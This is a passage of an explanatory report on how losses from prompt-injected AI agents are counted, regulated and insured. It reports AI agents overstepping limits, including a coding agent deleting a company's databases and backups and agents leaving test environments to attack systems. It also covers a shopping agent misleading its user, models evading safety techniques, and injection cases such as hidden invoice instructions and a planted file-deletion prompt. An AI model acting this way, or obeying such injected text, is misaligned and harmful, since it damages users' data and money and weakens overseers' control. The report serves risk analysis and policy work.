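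### An attempt recorded as a loss

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and separates incidents, in which AI has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it could do so. On 3 July 2026 it added an entry on the websites that tried to make agents pay for a fake Python licence or vouch for a fake DeBank. An AI-generated explanation in the entry classes the campaigns as an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential", and the AI-generated summary mentions financial losses.

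Zscaler had documented real websites that asked for money, but it had seen payments only in a closed test, so on that evidence the campaigns were a hazard.

The loss may have entered the story as people retold it. Zscaler itself had described its test results as "real-world impact". SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, could describe either what the attackers wanted or what they achieved. Three days after the OECD entry, Paganini (2026) used a similar headline, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*. The security company Rescana wrote of "confirmed cryptocurrency payments", which Zscaler had not confirmed.

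Other entries have the same problem. Zenity demonstrated its browser attacks at the Black Hat conference in August, and the summary in the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) described the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a flaw that the security firm Radware discovered and OpenAI fixed in December 2025. According to the summary, data thefts "had already occurred", but it mentions no victim.

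The monitor treats some alarming stories differently. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) covers a report that 32% of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the connections programs use to exchange data. According to the AI-generated explanation, the article reports no specific AI incident.

All these entries carry a disclaimer that they don't represent the official views of the OECD or its members. It is easy to lose when somebody downloads and counts the entries. A careful researcher would check the articles behind each entry for a victim, a date and an amount.

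### Two figures with no traceable source

A blog post puts worldwide losses from prompt injection at $2.3 billion in 2025 and attributes the figure to the security firm Recorded Future, but no Recorded Future report containing the figure has turned up. The post also wrongly describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as a Chinese company's customer-service product, so its other claims deserve little trust.

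Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI*, from March 2026, makes the $2.3 billion loss figure hard to believe. It gives no estimate of losses, predicts what the "first agentic data breach" will look like, and expects prompt injection to become a mainstream way of attacking companies. If the firm had just counted losses on that scale, it would probably have mentioned them, and would have had little reason to describe the technique's rise as still to come.

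The second figure is a 340% yearly increase in prompt injection, which writers credit to three different organisations. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, calls it the headline finding of a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that sets security standards. Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026) also credits CIS. AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* credits a 2026 report by OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* credits OrcaRouter, which also offers security controls.

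The writers also disagree on what rose by 340%. Kelly applies the figure to documented attempts, the other three apply it to attacks, and the blog post with the $2.3 billion applies it to financial losses. All three could have risen by the same percentage, but more likely, people copied the number and changed the words around it.

CIS's own announcements don't support the attribution. The figure is missing from the Center for Internet Security's press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), which Kelly lists as a source, and from its summary of the report, *Prompt Injections* (2026). It would be odd for CIS to omit the report's headline finding from both. Help Net Security's news account of the report, *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, doesn't include the figure either.

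The attribution to OWASP also looks weak. AI Magicx describes an OWASP ranking from early 2026 that puts disclosure of sensitive information sixth. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP published its 2026 ranking on 4 August and put that risk second for the second year running. No original source for the 340% figure has been found under any of the names given for it.

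A figure with a real source can also be misinterpreted. The bug-reporting platform HackerOne found that valid reports of prompt injection flaws had risen by 540% in a year. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, presents this as evidence that attacks are surging. Three weeks later, SonnyLabs published *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) with "540% Surge in Attacks" in its title. But HackerOne was counting flaws that researchers had reported for companies to fix, not attacks. Such reports can rise because more researchers are looking, or because companies have started paying for reports of this kind of flaw.

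### What a low count of incidents means

OWASP's 2026 ranking puts prompt injection first, as practitioners have for three years. Ranked by recorded incidents alone, it wouldn't have made the top ten. OWASP says the count understates the risk because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database.

Security controls may well be keeping the incident count low, in which case the low count is no reason to remove them. But the count would also be low if few criminals were trying, or if they were succeeding without anyone noticing. The incident data don't show which explanation is correct, and each calls for quite different spending on security.

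CIS called its examples "real-world" cases in which attackers had stolen data or manipulated AI tools, but Help Net Security describes several of them as proofs of concept. One example involved a real July 2025 update to Amazon's Q coding extension, which contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a fix two days later. The prompt's presence in the update doesn't show that any customer lost a file.

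### Where the FBI would file a hijacked agent

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people and companies that have lost money or data online. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. It sorts them into 26 crime types, none of which is for hijacked agents. The reported cases and examples discussed so far would probably end up under headings like these:

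| What happened | Likely crime type | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays the $88,000 invoice its agent forwarded | Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| A hijacked agent buys gift cards with its user's card | Credit card/check fraud | 18,774 | $283 million |
| The same user reports that her shoes never arrived | Non-payment/non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million |
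| An assistant leaks a company's files | Data breach | 3,963 | $435 million |
| A skill installs a program that steals passwords | Malware | 893 | $19 million |

The $88,000 invoice wouldn't stand out by its size, because the average loss reported in complaints about business email compromise was about $123,000. An investigator would have to read the complaint to learn that an agent had forwarded the invoice, and the complaint could mention this only if the victim knew.

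For 2025 the FBI also added the label "AI Related", which it can attach to a complaint of any type. PPC Land notes that this was the first time the FBI had tracked AI separately. The label covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

The label mostly covers crimes in which the criminals used AI themselves. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the FBI's examples, including cloned voices, invented social media profiles, forged identity documents and fake videos of public figures or relatives. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, or about 71%. Fraud through a hijacked shopping agent could receive the same label as fraud using a cloned voice, and nobody could separate the two in the published totals.

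SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI acknowledges that the figure could be too low. That description is fair for losses to criminals who use AI, but the figure doesn't set a minimum for losses from hijacked agents, which could account for none of it.

The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for crimes that victims don't report. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI. Both estimates, and its estimate for cryptocurrency, are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the group seems to have applied one multiplier throughout. Using a single multiplier assumes that victims of AI fraud report it about as often as other victims report other crimes. This method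 can't estimate losses from hijacked agents, because nobody has recorded those losses separately.

### How a real loss disappears

Victims can't report a theft that the agent's final answer hid from them, and those who notice it may take it for ordinary fraud. Suppose attackers hijack 1,000 shopping agents and one user in five finds out. If one in ten of those users complains to the FBI, the FBI receives 20 complaints. If a quarter of those complaints mention an agent, the FBI could label five as AI-related, among more than 22,000 others with that label. The real proportions are unknown, but some cases go uncounted at each step.

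Companies often have no duty to disclose security incidents, and they have reasons not to. US breach laws generally concern personal data, so a company that loses money to a false invoice may not have to notify anyone. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning important to investors, but a loss of $88,000 rarely is. The FBI describes a similar gap in ransomware figures, where losses look artificially low because some organisations report an attack without giving a loss, and the totals normally leave out lost business, staff time and repairs.

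Calculating the risk from a count of incidents also requires the number of tasks that agents carried out. A thousand hijackings would be alarming among a million tasks but much less so among ten billion. The companies that run agents can count their own tasks, but they keep the totals private.

Trends are also hard to interpret without a count of the tasks agents carried out, because total attempts can rise while attempts per task fall. The 340% increase, if real, would mean 4.4 times as many attempts as the year before. If agents had carried out ten times as many tasks in the same period, attempts per task would have fallen by more than half.

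### Guidance from CISA and tests from NIST

Governments have mostly asked companies to secure their agents and asked for much less information about what goes wrong. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on agents with partner agencies in spring 2026. The guidance is advisory, so it doesn't legally require companies to report hijacked agents.

Besides limited permissions and human approval, CIS recommends that state and local governments keep an inventory of the data and systems each AI tool can reach. The need is growing, as 82% of state and territorial technology chiefs told their national association in a 2025 survey that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. After an attack, investigators could also use the inventory to see immediately what the agent would have been able to reach.

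NIST, the US standards institute, has focused on measurement. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI systems, studied agent hijacking with AgentDojo, the test environment with the simulated bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on a 2024 Claude model. New attacks written for that model raised the rate to 81%. CAISI recommended looking at results for each kind of task as well as the average.

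In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and Anthropic was among those that replied. This work could lead to common tests and standards, which buyers currently lack. The tests would show how often an attack works when somebody tries it, but estimating losses also requires the number of real attempts and the cost of each successful attack, which the tests can't measure.

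### Would anyone have to report a hijacked purchase?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws to require AI developers to report safety incidents. It applies to companies that train the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

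In the case of the agent that bought $95 of gift cards instead of running shoes, the store and the bank have no duties under SB 53. Neither does the company that made the agent, if it built the agent on someone else's model. Only the model's developer might have to report the incident, and it may not know about the purchase.

The harm is also far too small for the law to apply. The law covers theft of a model, or loss of control over it, if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt here. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The shopping agent misled its user about the shoes, but it didn't deceive its developer.

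That leaves harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight is among the conduct that can qualify, so a hijacked purchase is arguably the right kind of event. But reaching the threshold would take about 10.5 million purchases of $95, or more than 11,000 invoices of $88,000, and they would all have to count as one incident. A single web page that hijacked ten million agents might meet that condition, but thousands of separate frauds using the same trick might not.

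New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its threshold for property damage is $1 billion, so developers would not have to report the gift cards under that law either.

If a developer reports an incident in California, the public might learn little about it. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and instead requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

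Legislators wrote these laws for disasters, so it would be unfair to judge them by how well they measure fraud. A duty to report every hijacked purchase could overwhelm officials with small cases, much as bug reports overwhelmed curl's maintainers. A more practical rule would require companies that run agents to report totals every few months for tasks completed, hijackings confirmed and money lost. Those totals would miss attacks that nobody noticed, but they would include the number of tasks, which is needed to calculate a rate of confirmed hijackings.

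### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand information from companies even if there has been no billion-dollar loss. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

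The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices. A company could be deceptive if it promised that its agent always asks before paying, but the agent sometimes paid without asking. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A $3 charge repeated across a million agents could therefore count as substantial harm, although it would be far below the threshold in SB 53.

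The FTC's inquiry might produce the best data on hijacked agents that any US authority has, since the companies can search their own logs for incidents and count the tasks their agents performed. It isn't known whether the FTC asked for this data. Material from its investigations is normally confidential, so the public may see figures only if the FTC brings a case or publishes a study. The companies under investigation also have reason to define "incident" narrowly.

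### What financial supervisors ask for

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that an AI agent may act without a person checking its work, go beyond what its user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct how it reached a result. The report created no new rules, but it suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions and deciding where a person must be involved. A firm with records of its agent's actions could work out afterwards whether an attacker had hijacked the agent.

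In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents. Financial firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess how much each could affect customers and the business. Supervisors could then find out which banks rely on agents for payments, but not how often those agents go wrong.

Payment companies in the EU already send regulators regular fraud figures, which are a more promising source than voluntary complaints. These figures separate payments the customer didn't authorise from payments a criminal manipulated the customer into making. The gift card purchase fits neither description well, because the attacker manipulated the agent, not the customer. A bank would have to pick one category, and the totals wouldn't show that an agent had made the payment.

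## Why insurers struggle to price agent losses

An insurer has to estimate how much hijacked agents will cost before it can price a policy. In September 2026, the US research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that they studied AI incident databases, federal lawsuits, state laws and the policy wording that insurers had filed with US state regulators.

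### Policies that exclude AI, cover it or don't mention it

Some insurers exclude losses caused by AI. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no figures on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The exclusions would matter little to a company whose agent paid a false invoice, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people, not the company's own stolen money.

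The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a far broader exclusion that applies to almost anything connected with AI, including a company's use of AI, dealings with AI suppliers, staff training and public statements. If an executive exaggerated what the company's AI could do and shareholders sued, a policy with this exclusion wouldn't pay.

Other insurers cover particular AI losses. Munich Re insures companies against models that perform badly or give false answers, and AXA XL covers poisoned training data at firms that build their own AI applications. Coalition covers AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell separate AI policies.

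The largest group of insurers provides silent coverage, meaning their policies neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI. RAND inferred this group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. The filings RAND read also leave out policies from insurers that don't have to file their wording, including some of the new AI products. An insurer can also exclude AI losses from one type of policy and not mention them in another.

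A customer whose policy is silent on AI may be covered, but RAND expects more disputes over such policies. The insurer has probably charged nothing extra for the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber". After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, companies claimed for computer damage under policies written without considering it. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyberattacks.

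AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC would gain from demand for separate AI policies, but Allianz Commercial, a large traditional insurer, shares the concern. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that the company believes confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure, because losses are hidden in cyber, liability and directors' policies.

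### Why the counts of incidents and lawsuits don't help

RAND examined 713 incidents involving generative AI and found that 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

Neither count gives insurers a loss history for agents. The deepfake incidents involve deceiving people, not the software that an attacker deceives to hijack an agent. The copyright lawsuits are about what developers did before anyone used the model. Not all of the remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits involve agents. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that only use AI barely appear in the data, though they are the most likely to ask a broker for cover.

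Crime statistics have no category for hijacked agents, and insurers have few records of their own. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI products they studied, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years. Their follow-up study compared insurers' coverage with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although the team found no recorded incident of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may cause losses that are never publicly reported, but insurers evidently didn't base their coverage on incident counts.

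### Frequency, severity and losses that occur together

An insurer needs to know how often a loss will happen (frequency), how much it will cost (severity), and how likely it is that many customers will suffer it at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an agent. The insurer should expect ten losses a year, costing $10 million in total. That average is the same whether the losses are independent or a single model failure hits all the firms together.

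If the losses are independent, the yearly total typically differs from its average by about $3 million (the standard deviation). If one shared failure causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, and the standard deviation is about $100 million.

Most real cases would fall between independent losses and perfectly correlated ones. For N firms, each with a probability p of losing an amount L, the standard deviation of the total loss is L√(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses.

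| Correlation between two firms' losses | Expected yearly total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10.4 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $31.6 million |
| 1 (all or none) | $10 million | $99.5 million |

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. It would be very hard to detect in a few years of claims.

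The variation affects the price because the insurer must have enough money to pay claims in a bad year. If losses are independent, $20 million would be enough in more than 99.8% of years, but the insurer would need $1 billion to cover one shared failure. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds $1,600 to each firm's premium in the independent case and $80,000 in the shared one. Before any other expenses, a firm would pay $11,600 for $1 million of cover in the independent case and $90,000 in the shared one.

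Few firms would pay $90,000 a year, nine times the expected loss, to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than two-thirds of businesses said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover against AI risks. That shows demand for cover, but not that firms would pay several times the expected loss.

The insurer also learns much less from experience when losses occur together. If losses were independent, it would see about 100 claims in ten years and could correct a bad estimate. If they all came from one shared failure, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no claims in that time, and a price based on that record would be far too low.

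### How one cause could produce many claims

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces losses for many insured firms at once. RAND describes several ways this could happen with AI. An attacker might find a weakness that many AI systems share, or a failure at a model supplier might affect all its customers. A court might also rule that a common way of using AI is unlawful, exposing many companies to claims for things they had already done.

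Many firms depend on the same suppliers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Attacks that work on more than one model could add to the risk from this dependence.

Insurers are used to some events that cause many losses at once, such as hurricanes. They can limit how many houses they insure on one stretch of coast, and they can measure a storm's strength. But an AI model's failure can affect users anywhere, so a dentist in Ohio and a shipping firm in Rotterdam could both suffer losses on the same day, and their insurer may not know that they use the same model.

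The firms using a model are unlikely to all lose money at once. An injection still has to reach each agent, and the agents have different permissions. A bank that requires a person to release every payment might lose nothing from an attack that empties another company's account. But as the table shows, losses can cause an insurer trouble even when they are far from perfectly correlated.

*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. Those claims would total more than $400 million only if they averaged more than $40,000 each. Ten thousand false invoices of $88,000 would cost $880 million, whereas 10,000 unwanted gift card purchases of $95 would cost less than $1 million. Many claims from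 one mistake are therefore a more serious problem for insurers when agents handle company payments than when they make small consumer purchases.

### Losses without an intruder

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had left controlled test environments and attacked companies' systems without direct human instruction, though no damage was reported. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, says Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies.

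Insurers write most cyber policies around a particular security event, such as an employee opening files without permission or a criminal attacking a server. An agent can cause a loss without such an event. The Reuters report gives the example of a company that gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws. With no hacker involved, the agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data.

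Salangsang describes a simpler real case from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used a valid access token with more permissions than it needed. If the company's cyber policy covered only break-ins, the insurer could argue that the loss was excluded because no break-in had occurred.

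QBE said that losses from a conventional cyber incident remain covered when AI leads to it, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". That helps policyholders when an agent lets in ransomware, but not necessarily when it deletes a database by itself. An MSIG executive said that insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI became able to carry out attacks. Beazley said that it was developing new cover. Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that in September Beazley added wording to its cyber policy to clarify how the existing cover applies to AI-related attacks.

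According to Reuters, most cyber insurers were clarifying their policy wording rather than adding exclusions. Some in the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations, and for losses from expensive decisions made by an agent that is working as designed. Some insurers may not regard the second kind of loss as a cyber event.

### Which policy would cover a hijacked payment?

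Suppose a company's AI agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions and pays $88,000 to a criminal. The company has several kinds of insurance, but the insurer could dispute coverage under each one.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Losses from a security failure or unauthorised access | Whether sending the agent an email counts as unauthorised access |
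| Crime | Theft by computer, or a criminal tricking an employee into sending money | Whether tricking an agent counts as either |
| Professional liability | Claims by customers over the insured firm's mistakes | Whether the firm that supplied the agent made a mistake |
| Separate AI liability policy | Claims by others over named AI failures | Whether it covers the company's own stolen money |

The company could argue under its cyber policy that the attacker took control of its software without permission. The insurer could reply that anyone may send the company an email, and that the agent used permissions the company had given it. Leung and colleagues say that cyber policy wording leaves this question unsettled, but they think prompt injection claims will probably remain mainly cyber claims, with separate AI policies covering what cyber policies don't.

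Much of the fraud wording in crime policies, which seem the natural cover for stolen money, assumes that a criminal deceived a person. Insurers have begun to adapt this wording for deepfakes. Coalition, for example, says its core cyber policy reimburses payments made because of them. But a deepfake still deceives an employee, so a policy that covers deepfakes may not cover a payment that an agent makes because of hidden text no employee saw.

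Professional liability insurance normally wouldn't pay the company for its own loss. The company would have to claim against the firm that supplied the agent, and that firm's policy might then pay. If the company built the agent itself, it would have nobody else to claim against.

Coverage could change if the agent only forwarded the invoice, as the October attacker intended, and an employee paid it. The criminal would then have deceived a person, which fits an ordinary crime policy much better. Two companies could lose $88,000 to the same email and have different coverage depending on whether the agent or an employee made the payment. They would need the agent's logs to prove what happened.

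The payout may also be small. Salangsang gives the example of $5 million in total coverage that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. For an $88,000 loss, the deductible matters more than that cap. A company that must pay the first $100,000 itself has no reason to make a claim, so the insurer may never learn about the hijacking. Insurers' data could therefore miss most small losses, just as crime statistics do.

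### Mapping 55 threats to 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues tried to cover the whole market by checking 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, a total of 1,430 combinations. For each one, three raters used public material to judge whether the product covered the threat, excluded it or left coverage unclear. In 969 cases, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there wasn't enough evidence. Of the other 461, the raters classified 243 (52.7%) as covered, 127 (27.5%) as unclear and 91 (19.7%) as excluded.

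This result is not directly comparable with RAND's finding that most insurers are silent, because RAND described insurers while Leung and colleagues counted products. Of their 26 products, 14 were included because they offered AI cover. All standard cyber policies counted as one product, even though many more firms hold them. The 52.7% is therefore not the chance that a typical company is covered.

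The study also relied on marketing material and public filings, not signed policies. The team counted a threat as covered if an insurer's website mentioned it, but warns that actual policy wording would probably support coverage in far fewer cases. Some of the threats overlap, such as prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, which the team counted separately.

Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that clearly covered or excluded Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. They conclude that insurers don't yet seem to base premiums on how a customer has set up its agents. Two firms might therefore pay the same premium even if one lets its agent send money anywhere and the other lets it pay only approved suppliers.

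That would make insurance a bargain for careless firms and discourage careful ones from buying it. In the Geneva Association's survey, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious incidents were more interested in insurance, which hints at this pattern.

### The case that insurers can manage

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think these worries are overdone. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that policies that don't mention AI already cover much AI liability, and that explicit cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They value the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Munich Re's estimate of nearly $15 billion for the whole world in 2025. By either estimate, though, insurers built a large business covering a risk they once knew little about.

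Cyber insurers had time to learn, however. Salangsang says it took a decade of claims to settle what the first cyber policies meant. Trout and colleagues think agents are changing too quickly for insurers to wait for data, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that trend continues, agents could complete tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start.

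They propose that insurers use tests and audits instead. An insurer would check a customer's safeguards against a published standard, have testers attack the customer's agents, and use the results to set the premium. They point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They think that, with enough cooperation, insurers could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030.

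The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance tied to an audit against its own standard, so the company would profit if others adopted the plan. The 37 authors also include employees of QBE, Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Romanosky of RAND, though the paper says that being listed doesn't mean agreeing with all of it. AIUC staff make a similar case in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. That article credits an insurance-funded institute's crash ratings with helping to cut road deaths per mile by 90% over the 20th century, though better roads and medicine must have helped too.

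An insurer can use tests to set relative prices. If the same attacks succeed a tenth as often against one agent as against another, the first agent's users should pay less. But attack success rates can rise sharply when attackers improve, and to work out what either group should pay, the insurer would also need to know how many attacks to expect.

An agent's permissions give firmer information about how severe a loss could be. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing agents by what they can read, delete or run, how far a mistake could spread, and how easily someone could undo it. It takes its loss amounts from related fields, with examples ranging from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. It does not estimate how often agents would cause such losses.

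Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for severe AI risks. An insurer could assume that one popular model fails and add up the claims its policyholders would make. The total would give the insurer an idea of its worst loss, but it would still have to guess how likely the failure is.

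An insurer can reduce its risk without a forecast by setting a low limit on each policy. If the insurer in the earlier example paid each firm at most $50,000, a failure that hit all 1,000 would cost it $50 million instead of $1 billion. Each firm would still bear $950,000 of its loss. Such a policy would be useful to a company worried about a few false invoices, but not to one worried about losing its main database.

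### Who would pay for a shared failure

Audits do less to reduce accumulation, because a thousand firms could pass the same audit and still depend on the same model. Using different models would help somewhat. If the 1,000 firms were split evenly among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation of total losses would fall from about $100 million to $57 million. That is still about eighteen times what it would be if each firm's losses were independent, and attacks that work on several models would make it higher.

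Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model suppliers for now, because ordinary policies can't bear them. For the largest disasters, they suggest government support, a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers it covers, and catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

A catastrophe bond needs a clear trigger, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude, and Leung and colleagues say that nobody has agreed on one for AI. An outage at a model supplier would be easy to measure. But if an attacker hijacked thousands of agents through a shared weakness, the supplier's service might still run normally, and a bond tied to outages would pay nothing.

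## What Anthropic's share prospectus told investors about agents

A company that sells AI agents and wants to list on the stock market has to tell investors about the risk of losses from hijacked agents, even if it can't estimate those losses. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. It published the filing on 26 October and amended it a week later.

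### What a prospectus has to contain

A prospectus describes a company to people who are deciding whether to buy its shares. It includes the company's accounts, says who controls the company, and lists "risk factors", which could reduce the value of the shares. SEC rules require the company to discuss the important risks and explain how each could affect it, but don't require it to give a probability or an amount of money.

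The SEC reviews a prospectus without vouching for it, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice saying so. Investors have to rely mainly on the threat of lawsuits. They can sue over an important false statement or a misleading omission without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that the risk factors therefore carry more weight than Anthropic's earlier public warnings about AI, which also helped its image as the careful developer.

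Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranks them among the most extreme in the history of stock market listings. Most headlines were about the possible end of humanity, but the passages on agents concern more ordinary harm, such as deleted files and unwanted payments.

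### What Anthropic says about its agents

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on a Reuters report, gives the fullest account of these passages. Anthropic's agents keep deep access to customers' systems and run largely on their own, sometimes for days. The company acknowledges that this makes errors, security flaws and unintended behaviour more serious. An agent could delete data or make payments, and either might be hard for the customer to undo.

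Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) quotes the company's warning that AI agents' autonomy "could increase the potential for harm". Reuters saw the prospectus in September, so the wording may have changed before the public filing.

Long runs give a mistake time to spread. If an agent accepts a false bank account number on Monday and nobody checks its work until Thursday, it may have paid several invoices to that account by then. A short run isn't necessarily safe either, since the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's databases needed only nine seconds.

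Anthropic also relies heavily on its own agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. If a model misbehaved in that work, it could introduce weaknesses into Anthropic's systems or later models, and those weaknesses would then reach customers. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure their behaviour. A drop in the number of detected problems would then be hard to interpret.

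### Whether limits on liability will hold

Software contracts often cap a customer's claims at roughly a year's fees. If a company pays $20,000 a year for an agent and the agent pays a criminal's $88,000 invoice, the company could recover at most $20,000 from the developer under such a cap. It would have to bear the other $68,000 or claim it from an insurer.

Anthropic warns that the liability limits in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do. For example, a court might refuse to enforce a limit if the developer had been grossly negligent. The limit also binds only the customer who signed the contract. If the agent leaked the private details of that customer's suppliers, the suppliers could sue, and the limit would not apply to them.

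Even an enforceable limit might not protect the developer if one weakness affected many customers. Ten thousand claims of $20,000 each would cost it $200 million.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. AI developers usually give these promises for copyright claims, so they may not cover an agent's mistakes.

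### Product, service or platform

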